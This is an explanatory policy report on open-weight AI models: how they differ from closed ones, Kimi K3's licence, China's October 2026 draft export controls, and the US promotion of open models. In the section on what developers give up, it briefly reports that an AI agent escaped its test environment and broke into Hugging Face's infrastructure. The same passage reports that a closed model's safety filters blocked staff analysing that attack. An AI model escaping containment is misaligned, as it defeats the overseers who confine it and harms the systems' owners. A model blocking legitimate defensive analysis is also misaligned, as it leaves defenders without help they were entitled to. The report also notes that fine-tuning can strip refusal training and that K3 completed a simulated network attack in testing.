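# Open-source AI as national strategy: why governments promote open models, how those models are evaluated, and whether releasing them is safe

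## What an open model is and what a government can do about it

Governments commonly use "open-source AI" to mean artificial intelligence models that anyone can download, run and alter. China, the United States, France and some smaller states promote such models to build up domestic industry, win influence abroad or depend less on foreign suppliers. Some of these governments also test the models for dangerous abilities, and in 2026 China and the United States began to consider limits on their release or use.

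A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, known as weights or parameters. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers over vast amounts of text and other data until the model predicts that data well. This is the expensive part, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a panel of experts wrote for governments, puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the file can then run the model to get answers, which is called inference and takes only the weights, a comparatively short program and suitable chips. They can also continue training the model for a while on data they choose, such as court judgments or conversations in Bulgarian. This is called fine-tuning, and it costs a small fraction of the original training because it starts from what the model has already learned.

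### From closed service to full release

Developers differ in how much of all this they hand over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access:

| What the developer offers | What a user can do | What a user cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Google's Flamingo) | Read about the model | Use it |
| An app or website (Midjourney v7) | Type requests and receive results | Build the model into other software |
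| A programming interface, or API (Anthropic's Claude 4) | Send requests from their own software | Change the model, or keep it if the developer withdraws it |
| An API with fine-tuning (OpenAI's GPT-5) | Train a custom version through the developer's service | Take that version elsewhere |
| Downloadable weights (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1) | Run, alter and copy the model on their own machines | Repeat the training, or inspect the data behind it |
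| Weights, code and data under a restrictive licence (BigScience's BLOOM) | Study the training as well as the result | Lawfully put the model to uses that the licence forbids |
| Weights, code and data without restrictions | All of the above, for any purpose | Nothing that the developer could have allowed |

The first four are closed models. A customer who fine-tunes one still depends on the developer's servers for every answer, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it independently. For most models that the press calls open source, developers release the weights but not the training code or data. "Open-weight" is a more accurate term for these models, though the definition of open source is disputed. In *AI openness* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, counted more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models)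 as open-weight.

### What a developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither the developer nor a government can recall them, because copies spread to computers outside their control. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where developers post models for download, can delete a file, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misuse. Someone determined will still find another copy. Flaws in an open model are also harder to fix, because its developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, while the provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once. In mid-2026 the US government moved to restrict access to the top systems of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it could do because each company controls who can use its systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*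 (2026) describes how the episode led users to look at open models, especially Chinese ones.

The holder can also change the model. Downstream developers have adapted open weights to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, reports more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. The same kind of adaptation can undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and researchers do not yet know how far developers can prevent this.

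The developer of an open model also cannot see what people do with it on their own hardware, as CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, pointed out. A closed provider can watch incoming requests for signs of abuse and close an account. Many users want the privacy that open models offer. When an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped its test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with a proprietary model, but its safety filters blocked the work. They then ran an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai on their own machines, which kept the sensitive data in-house, according to the American Action Forum.

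Much of the political argument arises because people with different responsibilities judge these properties differently. A health ministry that fears being cut off by a foreign supplier wants a model that nobody can recall, that its own engineers can change and that no outsider can monitor. An official responsible for preventing cyberattacks sees the same properties as a loss of the controls a closed provider has.

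### Free to download, expensive to run

Independence of this sort requires chips as well as the model file. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, as the programmer Willison (2026) recorded in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* on the day of its release. The model consists of 896 sub-networks called experts and uses just 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This greatly reduces the arithmetic but saves little memory, because the next token may need a different 16 and the machine has to keep all 896 available.

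vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to serving the model with a widely used program, accordingly gives a minimum of eight GB300 chips, among Nvidia's most powerful, and recommends several machines for real traffic. The user who wrote *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* managed with older chips. Each of those has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single server of eight, with 1,128 gigabytes in all, could not have held the weights, and the user needed two. Servers of this class sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

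Smaller models need less hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 takes up 595 gigabytes, and in January 2026 Willison expected a pair of $10,000 Apple desktops to run it. Some open models fit on a personal device. Anyone who wants to use the largest models but has no data centre will rent access to them. On K3's release day, seven companies offered it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Renting gives up some of the privacy and control that downloading a model was supposed to secure, because the host can see the traffic and can stop serving the model.

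### What a licence permits

A licence sets out what the holder may lawfully do with a model's weights. Permissive licences impose almost no conditions. The MIT licence, a standard software licence, lets anyone use, change and sell the work provided they keep the copyright notice. Custom licences add the developer's own terms. Moonshot released its K2 models under the MIT text plus one paragraph, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

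Moonshot AI's licence for K3 keeps the broad grant and the branding rule of its earlier licence, and adds a condition for businesses that sell access to models. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The threshold counts the whole group's revenue, so a cloud company with sales of $50 million needs an agreement even if little of that comes from K3. Internal use is exempt, so a bank of any size can run the model for its own staff free of charge. *Kimi’s Tightrope*, a newsletter analysis from Interconnected, calls the threshold "comically low" and predicts that nearly every cloud platform that resells models will exceed it.

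Moonshot describes K3 as open-weight and avoids the term "open source". But K3 may not qualify as "open weights" under the definitions proposed by the G7's digital ministers. They reserve that term for models whose licence has no restrictions, and call a model "weights available" if its licence limits commercial use.

Terms like these restrain only people who are willing to follow them, and a criminal with a copy of K3 can use the whole model regardless. But the terms give governments something to act on. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that American courts would let the government ban the mere use of downloaded weights, since a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A signed contract between an American cloud company and Moonshot is much more clearly a transaction, and US law already gives the government powers to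 block transactions with foreign firms.

### The instruments of a state

As in the K3 case, governments influence open models mainly through the people and companies that train them, host them, buy them or carry them across a border. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes this point about export controls, arguing that they can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

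A state can help most directly by providing money and computing power. Poland's digital ministry funded PLLuM, a family of Polish-language models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* lists PLLuM among six national projects built wholly or partly on weights from the French company Mistral, avoiding the cost of training from scratch.

Governments are also large customers, so they can favour or exclude open models through procurement. The American Action Forum reports growing speculation about an executive order that could limit which open-source tools US federal agencies use.

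A government can exempt open models from regulation at no cost to the treasury. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control but exempted any model whose weights were already public. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department as reasoning that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". By saying "currently", the department left itself room to change its position, but the Trump administration dropped the whole rule that May.

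Through diplomacy, governments have so far agreed mostly on terminology. In a non-binding document on AI openness, which is the source of the labels above, G7 ministers ask anyone who calls a model open to state which components they have released and on what terms.

A government can test a model to learn what it can do. Before Moonshot published K3's weights, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the two governments' AI testing bodies, tested whether the model could attack a simulated company network. TechInformed reports that K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, starting with access the testers had given it and facing no defenders. The two bodies did not need to restrict anything to publish this result.

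Export licensing is the most coercive of these tools, and China is now building a system for it. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft promises simplified licensing for open-source exports and exempts technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It does not cover access through apps, websites and APIs, so developers could still sell foreigners the use of a model without a licence, but may need one to send them the model itself. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

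### The developers

Most of the capable open-weight models of late 2026 are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 among them. DeepSeek brought Chinese open models to the world's attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through problems in writing before it answers. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, and has also tried offering its most advanced version only on its own cloud. Moonshot, founded in 2023, kept its first Kimi model closed, found little demand for it and opened the later ones. Z.ai makes the GLM series. Outside China and the United States, the main developer is Mistral, in France. Among American companies, OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first such release since 2019, and Google and Meta have long been major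 contributors. It is now less certain that Meta will continue releasing open models. *Consensus Drift* quotes the company's judgment that a frontier model was, in its current form, "not suitable for open sourcing". The best open models still trail the best closed ones by some months.

### The positions

China's leadership wants both open releases and control over them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for "security and controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. In the United States, an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August links American leadership to a strong open ecosystem at home, while the Trump administration has considered ways to discourage American firms from using the Chinese models that now dominate that ecosystem. France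 and other countries with fewer AI developers see open weights as a way to get AI that no foreign supplier can switch off. People concerned mainly with safety disagree about how much harm a release adds to what existing tools already make possible, and whether many small additions would amount to a large one.

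## China's position: promote open models, keep the power to stop them

China's official texts have endorsed open source in AI since 2017, and they usually also reserve a role for state control. For years the government had no dedicated procedure for applying that control to the release of model weights, but it drafted one in October 2026.

### Openness and control in the official texts

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017 and made "open source and openness" one of the plan's four basic principles. The passage calls for companies, universities and research institutes to share what they create, and for civilian and military users to exchange technology. Webster points out that the phrase then meant open-source development and the sharing of advances across sectors. Google's researchers had only just published the paper that led to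 today's language models, so the plan's drafters were not thinking of model weights. Officials still use the phrase in its wider sense, which now includes open weights.

Two documents from the summer of 2025 are more specific. In July, China released its Action Plan for Global Governance of AI, addressed to other countries. The plan proposes cross-border open-source communities to lower barriers for newcomers and keep countries from paying twice for the same work. It also calls for technical safety rules in those communities, and would let only non-sensitive technical resources flow freely. The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions, issued in August, instruct ministries and provinces at home. They mainly aim to spread the use of AI, with a target of more than 70% penetration for smart devices and AI agents by 2027. They include open source among the supports for this goal, calling for communities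 that pool models, tools and datasets, rewards for contributors, and projects that gain a following abroad.

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping set out "four views" on how AI should develop internationally. In the first, he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The second is to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he closed by asking for better measures "to guard against loss of control". Webster thinks that listeners who heard a commitment to open weights whatever the risk overlooked these later passages. Mandarin generally uses one word for both safety and security, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Webster cites, notes that "control" in this setting covers more than an AI system going rogue.

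Chinese policy paired development with security long before the debate over open models. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". An official could therefore cite these texts either to subsidise a release or to block one, and they contain no rule for deciding between the two.

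### What China gets from open models

The first benefit is at home, where a factory or hospital can download a capable model and adapt it to its own work without negotiating with the developer. This suits a government whose main aim is to get AI into use. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, points to the Chinese term "general AI", which refers to broad abilities used for development goals such as higher manufacturing productivity, with models tailored to particular industries. American laboratories, by contrast, use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a system that would match or surpass people at every mental task.

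Open models bring China users abroad, and it hopes goodwill and business will follow. Programmers in many countries use Alibaba's Qwen models in their daily work. Webster suggests that they may come to view China more favorably, and that some may buy services from Chinese cloud companies. China is pursuing the same aim through diplomacy with the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi launched in a July speech. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) counts 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy, and describes the body as a way of building infrastructure and skills in the Global South. Open models are useful for this because members can download them for free.

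Open releases bring start-ups the attention they need to raise money and hire. DeepSeek was little known outside its field before R1, and its success showed other founders what an open release could do. Open releases also make it harder for American companies to charge high prices for access to closed models, because customers can run capable alternatives themselves. Webster suggests this may appeal to Chinese leaders who want to respond to US chip controls, but that is a guess about motive, and the reason does not appear in official texts.

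Those chip controls are another reason to release models openly. A company that serves its own model answers users with chips it could otherwise use to train the next one. When it publishes the weights, users and hosting companies do much of that work on their own machines. This would help any developer, but it helps more in China, because the United States bars Nvidia, AMD and Intel from selling their most advanced chips there. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that the restrictions have pushed Chinese developers towards efficient computation and larger user bases, and that many keep their models open to gain those users.

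Jamestown's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* goes further, arguing that because China cannot accumulate hardware as the United States does, it lets developers around the world improve its software, which offsets some of the effect of the controls. The offset is only partial because a volunteer who adapts a finished model to Swahili, for example, improves that model but contributes none of the computing power its successor will need.

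Chinese official commentary also defends open models on safety grounds. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?"), published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, disputes the view, which it attributes to the United States, that powerful AI is safe only in a few hands. It argues that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer, so once the weights are public, universities, small companies and governments can all test the model and build protective tools. The argument is sound about testing, but it does not address what happens when a test finds something dangerous in a model that is already public.

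### What the state did and what companies chose

These advantages do not show that Beijing planned the whole thing. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Jamestown quotes, says "the government sets the stage, the market operates, and research does the heavy lifting". Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* is more cautious. It describes government support as a substantial cause of the models' success but not the only one, and says that support may not continue.

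The state's role is clearest in its policy texts, its encouragement of open-source communities and the official press. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) celebrated it as the world's largest open-source model and a new step for the country's AI. The state also contributed by not using its power to block the release.

Chinese AI companies seem to decide for themselves whether to publish a given model. Moonshot turned to open releases only after a closed model had found little demand, and Alibaba still holds some models back. Companies carrying out an order would be unlikely to open and close models according to demand. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, describes Chinese AI companies as successors to the American consumer internet firms, which gave products away to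 build an audience.

If Chinese companies release open models largely for commercial reasons, they could stop without any change of policy in Beijing. Stanford HAI considers the long-term viability of their business models uncertain, and K3's licence already moves away from openness by charging large hosting companies.

### Why Beijing let the releases happen

The Chinese government could have stopped the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, but it didn't. Webster infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in any of them. Conversations with Chinese and foreign experts led Webster to consider two dangers that might change the officials' minds.

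Webster doubts the common foreign prediction that open models will eventually help dissidents evade censorship and organise, and that the Party will then stop the releases. Reaching large numbers of people in China means using platforms that verify identities and monitor posts, so the authorities could probably trace the attempt whether or not AI had helped with it. Developers also train some political restrictions into the models before release, and regulations already cover AI services hosted in China. Running the strongest models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of equipment, which an underground movement would probably struggle to obtain.

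Cyberattacks are the more plausible trigger. Models that write software well can also find and exploit its flaws, and anyone could use a Chinese open model to attack a Chinese power company. Webster thinks this risk could lead Beijing to restrict open models, but that it evidently had not done so by August. American and British government testers had rated the leading Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber abilities, which gave Chinese officials some room to wait.

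### From closed meetings to a draft rule

Reuters reported on 7 July 2026, ten days before Xi's speech, that officials had already met AI companies to discuss curbing overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. According to Gradient Flow's blog post *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce led the talks, the state planning agency took part, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) were involved. The talks covered open and closed models. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and nobody had yet settled on any of them.

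Later that month, the heads of Chinese laboratories told visitors to the Shanghai conference that the government was not pressing them to close their models. Asia Society takes this as a sign that they might be overconfident. Alternatively, some companies may already have had an idea of what was in the draft, which did not ask anyone to stop publishing weights. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials began work on it in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies about it.

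A dispute over a company called Manus had meanwhile exposed a different gap. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No more running: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang, describes how Manus built a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. China's investment security office prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that the deal was off. The worry was that a foreign buyer would acquire Chinese technology by buying the company. In Rong's account, the case gave the new controls a considerable push, although it had nothing to do with open weights.

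On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) reproduces. It proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of controlled technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The catalogue has existed since 2001 and has two lists, one of prohibited technologies and one of restricted technologies. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation of the previous version, nobody may export a prohibited technology, while exports of a restricted one are subject to review under other laws. In practice, exporting a restricted technology requires a licence.

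### The tests for a restricted model

Under the draft, a large model's core technology is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions, which Rong sets out:

- The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Meeting one test is enough, so a small model is still covered if it ranks high enough. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the size limit, but Rong places it in the global top ten. The rank test also always covers ten models, whereas a fixed size limit covers more every year as models grow, including mediocre ones. However, the rank test is awkward for a company to apply, because Rong names no leaderboard, leaderboards disagree, and a developer can't be sure where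 a model will rank before anyone outside has used it. The ministries still expect exporters to work out for themselves whether a technology is covered.

The draft has separate tests for training data and use. Whatever its size, a model that provides a service goes on the prohibited list if it was trained on "core data", the most protected class in Chinese data law, and on the restricted list if it was trained on "important data". The draft restricts agent technology above certain performance levels, such as coordinating 60 agents at once, and prohibits high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It also prohibits technology for generating malicious code with AI and restricts technology for using AI to find software vulnerabilities.

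The commerce ministry explained its reasons in answers reported by Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). The first is that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could use tools that generate malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. This is close to the trigger Webster had thought most likely two months earlier. The second is to encourage open source, which explains most of the exceptions.

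The ministry's restrictions do not cover online access, technology already made public through open-source release or an academic paper, or lightweight versions of a restricted model that run on a user's own device. A company can get an automatic licence to open-source restricted AI technology or to install its model on a cloud it owns abroad, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control. The ministry says companies receive these licences almost immediately after applying.

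The abandoned American rule of January 2025 made a similar distinction, and it also set the threshold for closed weights at 10^26 operations. Unlike the American rule, the Chinese draft requires permission to publish, although that permission is supposed to be granted automatically.

### A model the size of K3, before and after release

Suppose that a Beijing company has trained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3, on data that raises no security concern. It exceeds the 2 trillion limit, so it is restricted without anyone having to measure its training or rank it. If the draft took effect as written, the company's options would be these:

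| What the company wants to do | Before it publishes the weights | After it publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access to foreigners through an app or API | No export licence needed | No export licence needed |
| Run the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available | No export licence needed |
| Install the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary export licence | No export licence needed |
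| Put the weights online for anyone to download | Automatic licence | Already done |

Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also describes the draft as restricting models above 2 trillion parameters, exempting those already open-sourced, and offering automatic licences for future open releases.

K3 is in the right-hand column because Moonshot published it in July, before the announcement. This treatment applies only to what a company has published, so training methods that Moonshot kept to itself and the weights of an unreleased successor would still count as unpublished technology. Rong therefore exempts the open versions of K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, but not Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model that also has more than 2 trillion parameters.

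The company would therefore find it easier to give its model to the whole world than to a single bank in Dubai. This is the reverse of what someone worried about misuse would want, since only the bank can sign a contract. It makes more sense if the main fear is another case like Manus, in which one foreign company gets exclusive use of something built in China, because no single buyer can have exclusive use of a model that is free to everyone. In an interview defending the draft in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade professor Cui Fan said that the catalogue would help stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies.

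The draft's entries on cyberattack technology are harder to apply to general models. A strong general model can write malicious code and find vulnerabilities even if its developer built it for neither purpose. If the ministries took the prohibition on malicious-code technology to cover such a model, an automatic licence would not help, because prohibited technology cannot be exported at all. The ministries have not said they read it this way, but of everything in the draft, this prohibition could most easily turn a worry about misuse into a ban on release.

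### Registration, and the first two companies through it

The licences will come only with the final catalogue, but since 16 October anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register first on a commerce ministry website. The rule covers selling the technology or its intellectual property, licensing it for use abroad, and any change that puts a foreign owner in control. It also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October. Exporters must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price.

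On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had then completed open-source releases and licensing for use overseas. The post does not identify the models. Some English-language reports presented the news as official permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) described the companies as cleared to go abroad, and *China won't stop its AI from going global* called the step an approval. This wording makes registration sound more demanding than it was. Under Announcement No. 48, companies supply information before they export and do not have to wait for a decision. The case shows that registration can be completed within six days and that companies have used it for open releases. There is no licence to apply for yet, so the case can't show how the ministry will handle applications.

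The comment period on the draft closed on 15 November. No final catalogue had appeared by early December, so the registration duty was still in force and the three tests were still proposals.

### A closing door or a reserve power

Those who think China is moving to restrict open models can cite the recent tightening of its rules. In the spring of 2026 a Chinese company could publish a model of any size without telling the commerce ministry. By the autumn it had to register the largest ones, and under the draft it will need a licence. The models that meet the tests are the ones foreigners most want. One option discussed in the summer was to keep the best future models in China. The ministry could also easily replace the automatic licence with an ordinary one, since it has promised to adjust the catalogue as technology develops. Rong, who is not hostile to the policy, describes it as the start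 of a phase that puts "technological sovereignty first".

The official reading is that China remains open, but now within a set of rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a state media account, observes that the ministry spent more words on what it would leave alone than on what it would control. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng, who took part in the consultations, told the account that officials had revised the AI entries over several months and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. They said companies now wanted clearer operating guidance. As state media, Yuyuan Tantian had good reason to be reassuring, but it also says the system will let regulators identify and block particular transfers that endanger national security, and give China more say in international rules.

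So far the evidence better fits a power held in reserve. The draft makes open publication one of the easiest ways to export a restricted model, two leading companies have published models since it came out, and there is no public case of a refusal. If Webster is right that Beijing could always have stopped a release, the power to refuse is not new, but officials will now hear about a release beforehand and have a routine way to say no. Advance notice is valuable to them because, under the draft, they give up control over a model once its weights are public. If a future Chinese model proved able to break into well-defended networks, the ministry would have to act when it received the application to publish it, and handling that application "nearly immediately" would leave very little time for testing.

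## The American position: open models as a means of leading, and the dissent

In 2024, when the strongest open models were American, the Biden administration decided against restricting open weights because it saw too little evidence of harm to justify a restriction. The Trump administration began promoting open models in 2025, after DeepSeek had shown that a Chinese company could release a model close to the best American systems. The administration hopes that American open models will keep other countries building on American technology.

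### The 2024 decision not to restrict

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose models that could also be used for military or otherwise dangerous purposes. NTIA's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, had to cover their benefits and risks and recommend a policy. The agency invited public comment in February 2024 and received 332 responses.

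NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring for dangers and preparing to respond, and accepting or even promoting openness. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, a chapter of NTIA's report, recommends the second. It advises against restricting weights "at this time" but keeps open the option of restricting some classes of model later.

The agency reached this view because it was uncertain, not because it had found open models safe. Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes its judgment that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", even with perfect predictions of how capable models would become. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. NTIA also admitted that it had "relatively little insight" into future models.

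It therefore proposed a permanent monitoring programme, outlined in a fact sheet (NTIA, 2024). Officials would conduct and support research on powerful models, choose indicators for particular risks, and set a threshold for each indicator at which policy might have to change. As a hypothetical example, the indicator for biological weapons could be how many steps of a laboratory procedure a novice gets right with a model's help, and the threshold could be a score well above the same novice's score with a search engine. If the evidence justified action, the government could restrict access to models or take other measures, such as controlling the materials an attacker would need. Officials would need the warning before a model's release, because nobody can recall published weights.

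*The White House's plan for open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes the report as far more positive about openness than Biden's order, but notes that NTIA had much less power to set the agenda. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

### DeepSeek and the Action Plan

NTIA wrote its report when many American open models outperformed most of the closed models that other countries could build. DeepSeek's R1 challenged that lead in January 2025, the month Trump took office, and American technology shares fell sharply within days. In July 2025 the United States and China published AI plans within a week of each other, and both endorsed open source. Takshashila Institution's *Open Source AI Becomes a Strategic Priority* suggests that this shared endorsement may be "the one true consequence of DeepSeek", since governments had realised that they could not control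 such models and might as well support them. The timing fits, but NTIA had already advised against restricting open models six months before R1, so DeepSeek more plausibly explains why Washington moved from tolerating them to promoting them.

The open-source section of the American plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in an archive of AI policy documents, begins with practical benefits. Start-ups can use open models without depending on a closed provider, businesses and governments can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics can run experiments that need access to the weights. The administration then turns to strategy: "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values." Because such models might become global standards in parts of business and research, they have "geostrategic value". The choice to release a model remains "fundamentally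 up to the developer", but the government should "create a supportive environment for open models". The section orders five actions:

- Help start-ups and academics rent large amounts of computing power by developing a financial market for it. Cloud companies often demand long contracts, and the plan proposes spot and forward markets like those for commodities.
- Work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models, data and software through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a scheme run by the National Science Foundation.
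- Build a lasting organisation to operate NAIRR.
- Publish a new national plan for AI research and development, under the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).
- Have NTIA bring together interested parties to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

None of these actions pays a company to train an open model, and the section attaches no budget or deadline to any of them.

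Researchers have since gained computing power through a separate programme, the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy runs to speed up science with AI. In July 2026 the department announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, including computing credits, access to models and some direct funding (Department of Energy, 2026). By October companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were contributing tools and credits worth $2.4 billion, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Several of these donors mainly sell closed models, so the sum measures support for research computing and is weak evidence of support for open weights.

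For small firms, the plan asked only for meetings, and the effect of those meetings would be hard to separate from the appeal of a cheap model. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told lawmakers in December 2026 that open-weight models were lowering AI costs across industry sectors, and gave this as a reason to preserve access to them. The claim covers companies of every size.

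A different part of the plan, on free speech, directed CAISI to test Chinese frontier models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI has since examined several, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's K3, and its tests now also cover cyberattacks.

### Why the best open models should be American

The strategic case for open models is that developers everywhere will build on whatever model is both good and open, and in doing so will adopt the technical standards, values and cloud services of the country that made it. Its supporters conclude that the best open models should be American.

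There is good evidence that developers build on open models. They have made many derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Stanford HAI places openness, alongside performance, near the top of the factors that decide which model people adopt. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* says Chinese models are gaining users even in the United States because they offer roughly 90% of the ability of an American model at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia distributes a compressed version of GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used to investigate its July break-in.

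The claim about what builders take with them is weaker, and it combines three claims. The one about technical standards has some support, since USCC reports that methods from Chinese laboratories have become normal practice across the industry. Programmers who learn one family of models also tend to write their tools for it.

The evidence that American open models spread democratic values is weak. NTIA hoped that these models would help AI develop in line with such values, but its *Geopolitical Considerations* chapter concedes that this "is not a given". The chapter cites a comment from CNAS that leading Chinese laboratories had trained models of similar ability using the design and training process of Meta's Llama. Those laboratories remain subject to Chinese rules on political content. Any user can do something similar on a smaller scale by fine-tuning an American model to express different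 values.

The cloud business from an open model does not automatically go to companies in its home country either. Anyone may host a permissively licensed model, and American companies were among those earning money from Chinese ones in 2026. Moonshot added a charge for large hosting companies to K3's licence, presumably because giving the model away had not brought it enough of that income. Chips may be a better route to lasting business. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that China is trying to build a full set of software connecting its open models to Huawei's processors. Hsu wants American laboratories to do the equivalent by working with the makers of vLLM and SGLang, two programs that serve models to many users at once, so that open models run best on American hardware.

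The conclusion also rests on the assumption that a good American model would displace a Chinese one. NTIA wrote only that developing countries with access to American open models "may" use those of rival states less. If developers pick the best free model, as the evidence suggests, they can switch again when a better one appears. The United States would have to keep producing the best one, and someone would have to keep paying for it.

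### The joint statement of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, supporters of open models feared that Washington might turn against them. On 21 July, days after K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese developers of stealing from American closed models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He raised the possibility of imposing sanctions and requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. According to *China blows past America on AI*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, the White House and Congress were weighing proposals to ban or severely limit open models such as K3.

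On 24 July a group of companies and organisations replied with a public letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that American leadership depends on spreading AI through factories, hospitals and farms, and cannot be judged by "one frontier AI model". They say open weights would help by letting organisations use cheap specialised models for routine work and pay frontier prices only for hard problems. Open weights would also prevent dependence on a single supplier. The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", including that altered copies are hard to trace or reverse, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They also want narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying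 by distillation, without restrictions on the technique itself.

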